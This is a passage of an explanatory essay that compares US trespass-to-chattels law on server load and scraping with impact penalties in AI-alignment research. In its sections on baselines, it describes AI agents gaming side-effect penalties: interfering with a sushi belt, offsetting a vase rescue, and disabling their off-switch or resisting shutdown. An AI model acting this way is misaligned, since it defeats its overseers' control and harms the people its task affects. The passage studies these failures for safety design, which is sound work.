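# Legal harm thresholds as a model for impact limits on AI agents

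## Background: harm to servers in law and side effects in alignment research

An impact limit is a rule, penalty or budget that keeps the unwanted effects of an AI agent small. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing or buying, on behalf of a person or organisation. Two groups have worked, mostly separately, on how much effect is too much. Since the mid-1990s, American courts have had to decide when automated traffic to someone else's computer is actionable, meaning serious enough and of the right kind for a court to grant a remedy. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed ways to make a system finish its task without disturbing everything around it.

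The hardest case for both the law and alignment research is a burden that many agents create together. A million agents that each look up a web page may cost the site's owner a great deal, even though each lookup costs almost nothing.

### How requests use up a server

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers. When a browser requests a page, the request arrives over the site's network connection. The processor works out a reply, often by searching a database, while memory holds the data, and the reply goes back over the same connection. Each of these resources is limited, and any processor time or bandwidth (the amount of data the connection can carry each second) used for one request is unavailable to others. A single request uses a tiny share for a fraction of a second, and nobody notices if that share would otherwise be idle. When requests arrive faster than the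 server can answer them, they queue, pages load slowly and some visitors get an error.

A federal court in California reasoned along these lines in 2000, in eBay's suit against Bidder's Edge, which collected auction listings from many sites. According to the Internet Law Treatise's *Trespass to Chattels*, Bidder's Edge sent eBay some 80,000 to 100,000 requests a day (about one a second), and the court found that this traffic took up at least some of eBay's bandwidth and server capacity.

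Bidder's Edge used a crawler, a program that visits many pages in quick succession and collects what it finds. AI agents are a different kind of software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, define them as programs that take in information about their surroundings, reason about it and act on their own to do what a user has asked. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, put the most weight on whom the software acts for. Earlier bots mostly did things for their operators that no human visitor could do alone, whereas a developer can confine an agent to tasks that its user could perform and is entitled to perform. Crawlers and agents overlap in practice, since an agent choosing a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages or hand that task to another program. Agents can also work through an ordinary browser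 in which the user is already logged in, so a site has trouble telling them from people.

For a server's owner, the shift from crawlers to agents mainly changes how many parties the load comes from. A crawler's load tends to come from one operator, whom the owner can try to identify, block or sue. The same load from agents may come from thousands of users with separate tasks, none of whom sends more traffic than a person with a browser would. Pattison and colleagues want platforms to restrict agents only to address concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on what counts as a concrete harm.

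### Trespass to chattels

The oldest legal tool for the problem is trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with another person's movable property. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.) Servers are movable property, so the tort covers them. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2101. Trespass to Chattels* (2025), the state's model instruction to juries, gives five elements that a plaintiff must prove:

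1. The plaintiff owned or possessed the property, or had a right to possess it.
2. The defendant intentionally interfered with the plaintiff's use or possession of it, or damaged it.
3. The plaintiff did not consent.
4. The plaintiff suffered harm.
5. The defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing that harm.

The notes to the instruction cite a 2022 appeal, *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate*, for the rule that a plaintiff who complains of unauthorised access to a computer system must allege damage or disruption to that system.

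Harm, the fourth element, is where most of the argument in the computer cases has fallen. Courts usually start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, drew up for courts to consult. Section 217 of the *Restatement 2d on Torts* defines the trespass broadly, as intentionally dispossessing someone of a chattel, or using or intermeddling with a chattel in someone else's possession. Section 218 then cuts liability back. The person who commits the trespass is liable to the possessor "if, but only if" one of four things is true:

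- (a) the trespasser dispossesses the other of the chattel;
- (b) the chattel suffers in its condition, quality or value;
- (c) the possessor loses the use of it for a substantial time;
- (d) the possessor suffers bodily harm, or harm comes to some person or thing in which the possessor has a legally protected interest.

A person can commit a trespass to goods and owe nothing for it. The standard examples, from William Prosser's treatise on torts, are a stranger touching someone's horse and a stranger sitting in someone's car. The law protects land more strongly. A defendant who intentionally enters another's land is typically liable even if the entry does no harm, as the American Bar Association's *Elements of Trespass Claim* explains, and may be liable even if they mistakenly believed they had the right to enter.

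The Restatement's official commentary explains that the law treats goods differently from land because an owner has only a slight interest in keeping others from touching a chattel, and the privilege of using reasonable force against a meddler already protects that interest sufficiently. The Supreme Court of California relied on this passage in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) when it applied section 218 to unwanted email. It added that a plaintiff who seeks only an injunction must still show actual or threatened injury.

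Part of the case for leaving harmless contact without a remedy is that owners can stop it themselves. This applies better to a parked car than to a website. A car's owner can tell a stranger to get out, and the closest equivalent for a website's owner is to block the traffic. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which people soon get around each new barrier. Where blocking stops working, this part of the case no longer holds.

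The rule is less settled than its wording suggests. Prosser noted a division of opinion among writers and a "surprising dearth of authority" on harmless contact. In *Analog Analogies*, Brady and Stern (2023) trace the disagreement to cases long before *Hamidi* and to the drafting of the first two Restatements. In their view, it is still an open question when a plaintiff can get nominal damages (a token sum) or an injunction for contact that leaves no lasting physical effect. The American Law Institute is now rewriting the property torts. According to *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement* (Newman and Smith, 2024), its members had approved new text on trespass to land by 2024, but the sections on conversion, the more serious tort of interference with goods, were still under revision. The property draft that members approved in May 2026 dealt with co-ownership, leasing and mortgages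 (American Law Institute, *Annual Meeting Daily Update*, 2026). Section 218 therefore appears to remain the working rule, and California's 2025 jury instructions still print it in full.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the US federal statute against unauthorised access to computers. Most civil claims under it need at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops disputed conduct before trial. A plaintiff who wants one must generally show likely success on the merits, likely irreparable harm, a favourable balance of hardships and consistency with the public interest. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity involved both the CFAA and a preliminary injunction. Pattison and colleagues read the injunction as a sign that a standard is forming under which an agent needs authorisation from the platform as well as from its user. Because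 that standard concerns permission, an agent could fail it without slowing the server at all.

### Side effects and impact penalties

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The robot would not be malfunctioning, because the designer left the vase out of the objective, and an objective in effect gives no weight to anything it omits.

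The problem can be stated precisely using five terms from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by having them try actions and scoring those actions. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot, the box and the vase are. An *action* is what the agent does next. The *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state, sometimes by assigning probabilities to several. The *reward* is a number that scores each action, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the reward.

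A penalty for breaking vases would protect only the vases. The robot could still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could identify and penalise every possible disruption in advance. They suggested penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. They also treated side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, the harms that one party's activity causes others, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. This view resembles section 218, which covers harm to a possessor's interests but not mere contact.

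Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the general penalty as a formula. At each time step *t* the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The resulting state is *s*ₜ₊₁, which the designer compares with a baseline state of the world, *s*′ₜ₊₁. The function *d* measures the distance between the two, and β sets how heavily that distance weighs against the task. Designers can choose the baseline and the measure separately. Several baselines use a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Turner and Multicore's *Impact Regularization* lists relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as the two main approaches, which differ in how they measure the change.

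The formula has to allow some damage. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. In an invented example, each task is worth 10, the detour round the vase reduces the reward by 1, and a broken vase or a few broken eggs measure 3 on *d*. With β at 1, walking through the vase yields 7 and going round it yields 9, so the robot goes round. The omelette also yields 7, which is better than the zero for doing nothing, so the robot breaks the eggs. If β is 0.2, the penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.6, less than the loss from the detour, so the robot breaks it. If β is 4, the penalty for breaking the eggs is 12, so the robot doesn't make the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would also rule out the omelette, however high the reward.

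### Borrowing the structure of law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Applying ideas from tort law to the design of AI agents is one example. The paper divides the field into three pathways. The first takes the content of the law as a target, so an agent marketing a product would avoid fraudulent claims as a human seller must, whether or not the law of fraud formally applies to software. The second uses lawyers' methods of interpreting texts and reasoning from precedent to guide an AI system where its instructions are ambiguous or incomplete. The third uses legal concepts and institutions as a structural blueprint. For example, the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, limits an employee's authority and sometimes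 requires the employee to ask for clarification. A designer could build similar limits and requirements into software.

Using the harm threshold in trespass as a model for impact limits belongs to this third pathway. A rule that an agent must obey the law of trespass would belong to the first. That rule would forbid whatever a court in the relevant jurisdiction would find actionable and allow everything else. A designer who borrows the law's structure takes up the questions that courts have faced but treats their answers as suggestions. The designer can set the limit well below the point at which a court would step in, or count harms that the tort leaves out. A ruling that some traffic was lawful does not show that an agent ought to send it. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" and distinguish it from regulation of the people and companies that build or use AI.

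Desai and Riedl similarly adapt agency law, treating it as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and looking for ways to satisfy it in software, instead of imposing rules written for people on programs. Trespass law may be harder to adapt. A court usually rules after the event, on a dispute between named parties who have each had a chance to present evidence. An impact limit has to work before or while the agent acts, and often has to rely on the agent's own estimate of what its action will do.

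### The archive example and the five choices

An invented case makes it possible to compare the two traditions on the same facts. A public archive runs a server that can answer 100 requests a second. People use 60 of those. Each AI agent sends 0.01 requests a second, which is one every 100 seconds, or 864 a day. The spare capacity is 40 requests a second, so the number of agents that exhausts it is

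$$\frac{100 - 60}{0.01} = 4{,}000$$

For simplicity, the server answers up to 100 requests a second without delay and drops the rest, although real servers slow down before they fail. It would take roughly a hundred of these agents to match the traffic that Bidder's Edge sent to eBay.

An aggregate burden is the combined harm of many actions, each of which does little or no harm alone. For example, if a server can handle 100 requests a second and each AI agent uses one ten-thousandth of that capacity, the first 4,000 agents delay nobody. With 5,000 agents, total demand reaches 110 requests a second, 50 of them from agents. Ten requests then fail each second, and these will include some from people. Removing any one agent would still leave an average of 9.99 failures a second.

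Anyone who wants to write an impact limit for these agents has five choices to make.

1. **Which effects count.** Failed requests are the clearest candidate. The archive may also pay for extra electricity, or for staff who spend their days trying to block agents.
2. **What to compare them with, and how to measure the difference.** The baseline could be an archive with no agents at all, or the same archive with one agent missing. The measure could be requests, money or visitors turned away.
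3. **Where the line falls.** The limit could be a fixed cut-off, a price on each request or an allowance that the agent spends as it goes.
4. **Whose actions to add together.** The sum could cover one agent, all the agents of one user, all those that run one company's software, or every agent that visits.
5. **How to divide a joint effect.** If 5,000 agents cause 10 failures a second, each might answer for a five-thousandth of the damage, for all of it, or for none.

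These choices constrain one another. Suppose a designer counts only failed requests and compares the archive with and without one agent. As long as no more than 4,000 agents are present, each agent scores zero, so no threshold above zero will stop the next one from joining.

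## Deciding which effects count as harm

Every request changes the server that receives it, if only for a moment. If every such change counted as harm, ordinary browsing would be unlawful, so courts and designers of impact limits have to decide which changes matter. California's courts, and federal courts applying California law, count only damage to the computer and interference with its operation that is serious enough to measure. They developed this rule in disputes about telephone lines and unwanted email.

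### Overloaded systems and lost goodwill

In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), the defendants ran an automated dialling program against a telephone company's system to find authorisation codes that would let them make free calls. The record contained no evidence that they made any. But the program overburdened the system and prevented some subscribers from getting a line, and a California appeals court accepted this as the injury that trespass to chattels requires.

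Federal courts soon applied the same reasoning to spam. The leading case is *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), from Ohio. CompuServe, an internet and email provider, gave evidence that mass mailings, especially those from nonexistent addresses, placed "a tremendous burden" on its equipment by filling disk space and draining processing power that subscribers needed. A court in Virginia followed this decision in two suits by America Online. One advertiser in those suits had allegedly sent more than 92 million messages in seven months.

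The CompuServe court also treated a loss outside the machines as harm: the goodwill lost when some subscribers allegedly cancelled the service because of the spam. It cited paragraph (d) of section 218, which covers harm to a person or thing in which the possessor has a legally protected interest. The California Supreme Court later pointed out in *Intel v. Hamidi* that the Restatement's commentary confines that paragraph to bodily injury and damage to other goods or land, so it does not cover goodwill. The California court quoted two legal writers, Quilter and Burk, who objected that CompuServe had broken the link between the trespass and the server, and Burk thought judges could now look for impairment wherever they liked.

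The objection is reasonable, since a company loses some goodwill from almost anything that annoys its customers. But CompuServe's customers were complaining about how well its email worked, so their departure was at least evidence of a problem with the system. The California court did not decide whether lost goodwill could ever count as harm.

### Intel v. Hamidi

Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months to Intel's employees, criticising how the company treated them. Each went to thousands of addresses, as many as 35,000 according to the website of the group he ran. He took people off the list if they asked. Intel tried to block the messages, but he got round the blocks by sending from different computers. In March 1998 Intel demanded in writing that he stop, but he sent another mailing that September. Intel's managers concluded that he had not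 breached the company's security, and there was no evidence that its computers had slowed down.

Intel sued for trespass to chattels, then dropped its claim for damages and asked only for an injunction. The trial court granted one by summary judgment, deciding the case on undisputed facts without a trial, and an appeals court upheld the order. In June 2003 the California Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three. The majority held that the tort does not cover an electronic communication that neither damages the recipient's computer system nor impairs its functioning. Intel had to show "some measurable loss" from the use of its system, and it had not. The court distinguished the eBay case, in which the ruling was based partly on the likelihood that other crawlers would copy Bidder's Edge.

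Intel pointed to several effects, but the majority counted none of them as harm. Each message briefly occupied part of Intel's processors and storage. Under the Restatement's commentary, however, a loss of use must last long enough for someone to estimate its cost, and Intel had no evidence that delivering the messages added to the cost of running its system. The low volume helps explain why. If all six mailings had reached 35,000 addresses, Intel would have received 210,000 messages in 21 months, an average of one every four or five minutes, although in practice they arrived in bursts. America Online's 92 million messages arrived about 1,300 times as fast.

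The same test gives a clear answer in the archive example. Each request uses a hundredth of a second of the server's capacity. With 4,000 agents or fewer, nobody suffers a loss, so there is none to estimate, but with 5,000, the archive could count ten failed requests a second.

Intel complained mainly about the messages' effect on the people who read them, since employees and managers had spent time discussing them. The court compared this to the distress of reading an unpleasant letter, which does not injure the mailbox. Burk had called theories like Intel's "impairment by content", and the majority feared that accepting one would turn unwelcome telephone calls and even television signals into trespasses. The majority pointed Intel to other torts, including defamation and interference with contract. Each has its own requirements, which a company could avoid if it could sue over the equipment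 instead.

The tort also did not cover the hours that employees lost, because employees are not chattels. Justice Brown, who dissented, calculated that if Intel received 200,000 messages and each took six seconds to skim and delete, employees would lose about 333 hours, or 42 working days. An employee who received all six messages would have spent 36 seconds on them over almost two years. The burden is the sum of many small demands on people's limited attention. An AI agent that sends people things to read, such as proposed changes to shared software, can impose the same kind of burden without slowing any machine.

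Intel's technical staff had also spent time trying to block the messages. The majority called it circular to base the harm in a tort on the cost of preventing that harm, because a plaintiff could then create an injury for any supposed tort by spending money on it. Justice Mosk, in a dissent that Chief Justice George joined, answered that some of the spending dealt with disruption that had already happened. He added that part of the value of a private system lies in its owner's ability to keep intruders out. (The CFAA draws this line elsewhere, and lets some costs of responding to an intrusion count as loss.)

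The circularity argument is most convincing against an owner who hires someone to stop harmless traffic. It is weaker when the traffic would do damage if nobody blocked it. Suppose the archive's staff work all day to keep out 1,000 of the 5,000 agents. No requests fail, so the archive can't show a court any impairment, but requests would have failed if it hadn't paid the staff.

Spare capacity raises a similar problem. Brown noted that Intel paid for a high-capacity system to avoid slowdowns and crashes. She argued that, on the majority's reasoning, Intel would do better to save the money and collect damages after a crash. Mosk called this a perverse incentive to buy less capacity. In the archive example, 5,000 agents bring total demand to 110 requests a second. If the archive had bought a server that could answer 120, the same agents would do no harm that *Hamidi* recognises, even though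 the archive had paid for the extra capacity. Senders usually can't see how much capacity a recipient has, so, as Mosk observed, people who send bulk messages never know when they will cross the line.

The dissenters also read section 218 more broadly. Paragraph (b) lists a chattel's "value" alongside its condition and quality, and Brown took this to include its value to the particular owner. Her example, from the Restatement's commentary, was a toothbrush that the owner will not want back after a stranger has used it, even though it may be physically unchanged. Mosk compared Hamidi to someone who enters a private mailroom, takes over the mail cart and drops leaflets on 30,000 desks. The majority thought such comparisons obscured the fact that Intel had an email system for communicating with the outside world and Hamidi had used it to communicate.

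Brown's reading would have counted real losses as harm. But owners largely decide what lowers a thing's value to them, so almost any use an owner disliked would qualify. In effect, people would need the owner's permission even for uses that did no other harm.

### Treating a server like land

Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued openly for requiring permission. In a brief for several industry groups, he urged the court to extend the rules of trespass to land to all interactive websites and servers, so that owners could sue over any unauthorised electronic contact without proving injury. He argued that a server resembles a plot of land because, although it can be moved between buildings, it has to stay at a known address in cyberspace to be useful. He also argued that owners would still admit most traffic because they benefit from it, and that where an owner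 refused, the two sides could negotiate a licence.

The California Supreme Court rejected the argument that a computer server should be treated as land because it has to keep a known address. The court replied that a telephone also has to keep a known number, and nobody treats telephones as land. Treating servers as land would not have helped Intel anyway, because under California law an intangible intrusion onto land, such as an electromagnetic transmission, is a trespass only if it does physical damage.

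Epstein's opponents disputed his economics. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, warned that internet users would need advance permission from everyone they wanted to contact and from the owner of every server along the way. Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, had argued that the network would lose value if machines had to negotiate before entering each site, and that eBay itself gained from the openness it wanted to restrict. The majority thought it would be rash to create such a rigid rule while the economic question was unresolved, and left the matter to the legislature.

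Much of this dispute was about the burden of asking permission. Lemley's warning was persuasive for people writing emails in 2003, but it is less persuasive for AI agents, which could check a machine-readable policy on each visit with almost no effort. Lessig's worry still applies, because a system that makes permission easy to get also makes it easy to refuse, and many sites might close themselves to agents that do no damage.

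A rule based on trespass to land would address the aggregate burden, but bluntly. The archive could turn away the 4,001st agent without proving anything about that agent's effect, but it could also turn away the first agent while capacity for 40 requests a second was unused.

### Copied files and AI crawlers

*Hamidi* concerned unwanted messages sent into a company's system, while the California Court of Appeal's *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate Insurance Company* (2022) concerned the alleged copying of files from a third party's database. The plaintiffs alleged that two investigators working for three insurance companies hacked the database almost daily for 15 months and copied about 33,000 litigation files, which lawyers and their clients had uploaded for workers' compensation and personal injury cases. The insurers' side then allegedly used some of the documents to defend claims.

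The plaintiffs conceded that the hacking had not damaged the system, corrupted the files or stopped anyone from using them. They said the harm was the loss of privacy and confidentiality. The court held that this was not an injury to property, so the trespass claim failed even if everything in the complaint was true. It expressed no view on whether the plaintiffs could have sued for invasion of privacy or under California's computer crime statute. It also cited an earlier federal case, *Vertkin v. Vertkin* (2007), in which the defendant had allegedly installed software that secretly recorded the plaintiff's keystrokes. The privacy claim in that case was adequate, but the trespass claim failed on the same allegations. An AI agent could pass this test while copying every confidential file on a server, as long as it didn't delay anyone's requests.

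The impairment must also affect property that belongs to the plaintiff. Internet Cases' *X can claim trespass to chattel in data scraping case* describes a suit by website owners against Google, whose search app had displayed advertisements over their pages. In January 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the trespass claim because the copies of the pages were on users' phones and the site owners did not possess them. On that reasoning, an agent that hides or rearranges parts of a page on its user's own device would not be trespassing against the site. In a 2019 New Jersey case, by contrast, the court let a trespass claim proceed after a Sony software update had left a customer's device completely useless.

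X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, over scraping (the automated copying of data from web pages). In May 2024 a federal court in California dismissed X's claims about improper access to its systems, including trespass to chattels, according to Skadden (2024). The Hindu reported that the judge said X had not alleged harm to its servers, and that breaking X's terms of use was not in itself trespass. X then rewrote the complaint to allege that the scraping had overwhelmed its servers, caused glitches and forced it to buy more capacity. In November 2024, Internet Cases reports, the court let the claims based on server impairment proceed but rejected those about copying and reselling data, because they conflicted with federal copyright law.

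That ruling meant only that X had described a harm of the right kind. In June 2025 the two companies reported a settlement in principle (MLex, 2025, *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping*), and the judge paused the case (Eslinger, 2025, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*). The allegations about X's servers had not gone to trial. The allegation that X bought extra capacity because of the scraping would have been awkward to classify. The purchase looks like a cost that the scraper imposed, but it is also money spent to prevent a slowdown, and counting that money as harm is close to the reasoning that the court in *Hamidi* called circular.

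Reddit's suit against Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, raises the question of which effects count as harm when a crawler allegedly gathers training data. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit sued in a California state court on five state-law claims, including trespass to chattels. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. Federal copyright law overrides a state claim that protects the same rights, unless the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found such elements in all five claims, including "technical trespass and server impairment", and sent the case back to the state court.

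Her order decided which court would hear the case but left open whether Reddit's servers had been harmed. Loeb & Loeb (2026) explain that the trespass claim survived copyright preemption for the same reasons as the unjust enrichment claim, which rested on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. Those allegations will not be enough to prove trespass in California, where Hamidi won even though he had evaded Intel's blocks. The order also cites 100,000 alleged visits by bots. Bidder's Edge sent eBay about that many requests in a day, but spread over a year they would be about one every five minutes. Reddit would still need evidence that the visits impaired something.

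The argument has since moved further from server load. In August 2026 Anthropic asked the state court to dismiss the case, arguing that copyright law overrides Reddit's claims, and the two sides debated the point for almost two hours, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

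A New York ruling that month in Reddit's suit against Perplexity and the data company SerpApi was also based on other grounds. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that the court let Reddit pursue claims that the companies had evaded technical measures protecting its content, but dismissed its claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law overrode them.

Copyright law may defeat a state-law claim about copying alone, but a claim about server impairment has a better chance of surviving. Website owners therefore have a reason to allege impairment even when their main concern is the copying, so a trespass claim in a lawsuit over AI is weak evidence that the AI system slowed anything down.

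### Choosing the variables for an AI agent

Designers of impact penalties face a more extreme version of the law's choice about which effects count, because a penalty on all change would leave an AI system unable to act. Even switching the system on rearranges particles, and the differences spread over time. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, address this by "coarse graining", which means describing the world by a chosen set of variables and treating two possible worlds as the same if those variables have the same values. Their example variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

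The AI system then estimates how likely each set of values is if it is switched on, and how likely it would be if nobody had ever switched it on. One version of the penalty is the largest gap between the two:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Here *X* means the system is on, ¬*X* means it is off, and *V*<sub>w</sub> is the list of the variables' values in world *w*. The system maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is its score on the task and μ is the weight of the penalty *R*, like β in Krakovna and colleagues' formula.

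Suppose a designer chooses one variable, whether the archive's server becomes overloaded tomorrow. The chance of an overload is 10% with the system off and 11% with it on, so *R* is 0.01. Now suppose the system also copies every confidential file in the archive. If the copying adds no load, *R* is still 0.01, because the variable does not measure who has read a file. The plaintiffs in *Casillas* lost for much the same reason.

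Armstrong and Levinstein propose using "millions if not billions" of variables, as broad and diverse as possible. They hope that even a very powerful AI system could not take control of the world without disturbing at least some of them. The designer then doesn't need to specify exactly what people value. Courts have a reason to recognize fewer kinds of harm, because each kind they add exposes more people to lawsuits.

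Even with a long list of variables, someone must decide which ones to include. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the list cannot include the system's own electricity consumption, which directly reveals whether the system is on, but can include a whole county's consumption if the system's share is likely to be "lost in the noise". This is reasonable for one system, which could not run if its own consumption counted. But it means that the electricity used by any one system does not count, much as momentary use of a processor did not count in *Hamidi*.

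The designer also has to round variables that change continuously. If the designer records the archive's failures to the nearest whole number per second, 9.99 and 10 are the same, and the 5,000th agent appears to have changed nothing. The coarseness of the rounding determines which changes are too small to count, as the requirement of a measurable loss does in court.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest replacing physical variables with a large set of utility functions, each of which scores how good an outcome is by some standard. The penalty would depend on whether knowing that the system was on changes the expected score under any of these functions. It could count lost privacy or wasted working hours if at least one function gave weight to them. The designer would have to choose which values to include instead of which physical facts to measure. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that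 an AI system could select a set of functions likely to include the ones humans actually have, but people would then depend on that selection.

The courts' short list has practical advantages over both versions. A judge can check server logs for delays or failures. An owner cannot claim injury merely because they dislike a visitor, and critics such as Hamidi can send unwelcome messages without being liable for how people react to them. However, the list only makes clear which kinds of harm count. Someone who knows that slowing a server is actionable may still not know how much traffic will slow it.

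The list can also be short because trespass is one tort among many. In both *Hamidi* and *Casillas*, the judges pointed to other claims that might cover the injuries they excluded from trespass. An impact penalty that copied the trespass list would leave those injuries uncovered unless the designer added variables for privacy and people's time or gave the agent separate rules about them.

Some of those additions would be hard for an agent to measure. It can count its own requests and record which files it opens, but it cannot tell how long the archive's staff spend blocking agents, or how many other visitors get an error, unless the archive publishes those figures. A designer might therefore count requests instead, even though most requests do no harm.

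## Choosing the comparison and measuring the difference

An effect is a difference between two situations, so the penalty formula from Krakovna and colleagues needs a baseline, *s*′, and a measure of deviation from it, *d*. A bad choice of either can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Much of the early evidence comes from gridworlds, small simulated worlds where the agent moves one square at a time.

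### Three baselines and how they fail

The most obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if nothing but the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, but it receives a penalty once the person has eaten, because the world can't return to its starting state. It can avoid the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

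The same thing could happen at the archive. Suppose people send 60 requests a second when an agent arrives, and an hour later they send 70 a second. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for the extra ten, and it could reduce that penalty by keeping people out.

The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar baseline, in which nobody ever switched the system on. The person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to change something for the better. In another of the gridworlds, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so as long as the real vase stays whole, the world differs from the baseline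 and the agent is penalized for the difference at every step.

Suppose the penalty is 1 point a step and 18 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase safe, it scores 50 − 18 = 32 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps after the rescue, it scores 50 − 3 = 47. The agent therefore does better by collecting its reward and then undoing the rescue, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, gives a grimmer example, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

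Under the *stepwise inaction* baseline, the designer compares the world after each action with the world if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, the next baseline includes the safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the immediate difference looks small. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also has it on the belt and about to break. Similarly, an agent at the archive could schedule a huge download for midnight. The scheduling request takes a hundredth of a second, and by midnight the download is already part of the baseline.

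*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives an example in which the error is large. An agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the penalty depends on how much its action changes its ability to stay on. If it disables the switch at step 1, it stays on indefinitely, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If it does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, which is worth γ/(1 − γ). The difference is exactly 1. Comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would instead give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996, the value in the paper's experiments.

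The usual fix is a *rollout*, in which the designer simulates two futures. One starts after the action and the other starts after doing nothing, and the agent stays idle in both. The vase on the belt then breaks in only one of them. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later moments.

Using inaction as the baseline also has problems. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that a simulated agent cannot control its landing once it has jumped. They also doubt that inaction is always a safe baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing means a crash, and almost anything it does will look harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues had made the same point about a winding road, where the agent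 would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing.

### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

Krakovna later turned against the stepwise baseline because of an example about a door. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so anyone would want it to close the door. With rollouts, however, the agent receives the whole penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. A measure that penalises any change even adds a further penalty for closing it.

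In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Krakovna therefore favoured something closer to the plain inaction baseline and suggested using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. If the designer rewards the agent for every step at which the vase is whole, and not just once for rescuing it, the agent has no reason to break it afterwards.

Lindner and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore later damage. Many tasks have no finished state that a designer could reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues would separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the steps it took along the way, which it may undo. That requires a model of what causes what. Turner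 told AXRP that such distinctions might work in practice but would probably be messy and open to exploitation in unusual cases.

A related dispute is about chance. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities, because in a chaotic environment any one simulated future will differ from the real one for reasons unrelated to the agent. This suits the archive, where luck partly determines which requests fail during an overload. One extra request could completely change who gets an error while barely changing how many people do. Krakovna sees a drawback to averaging, which is that it doesn't distinguish cases where the agent should act differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will walk in and eat the sushi. The agent should let them eat it if they come, and leave it alone if they don't. Krakovna had no satisfactory answer for environments that involve chance.

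### Relative reachability

The designer also needs a measure of distance. Krakovna and colleagues start with how easily the agent can get from one state, *x*, to another, *y*:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

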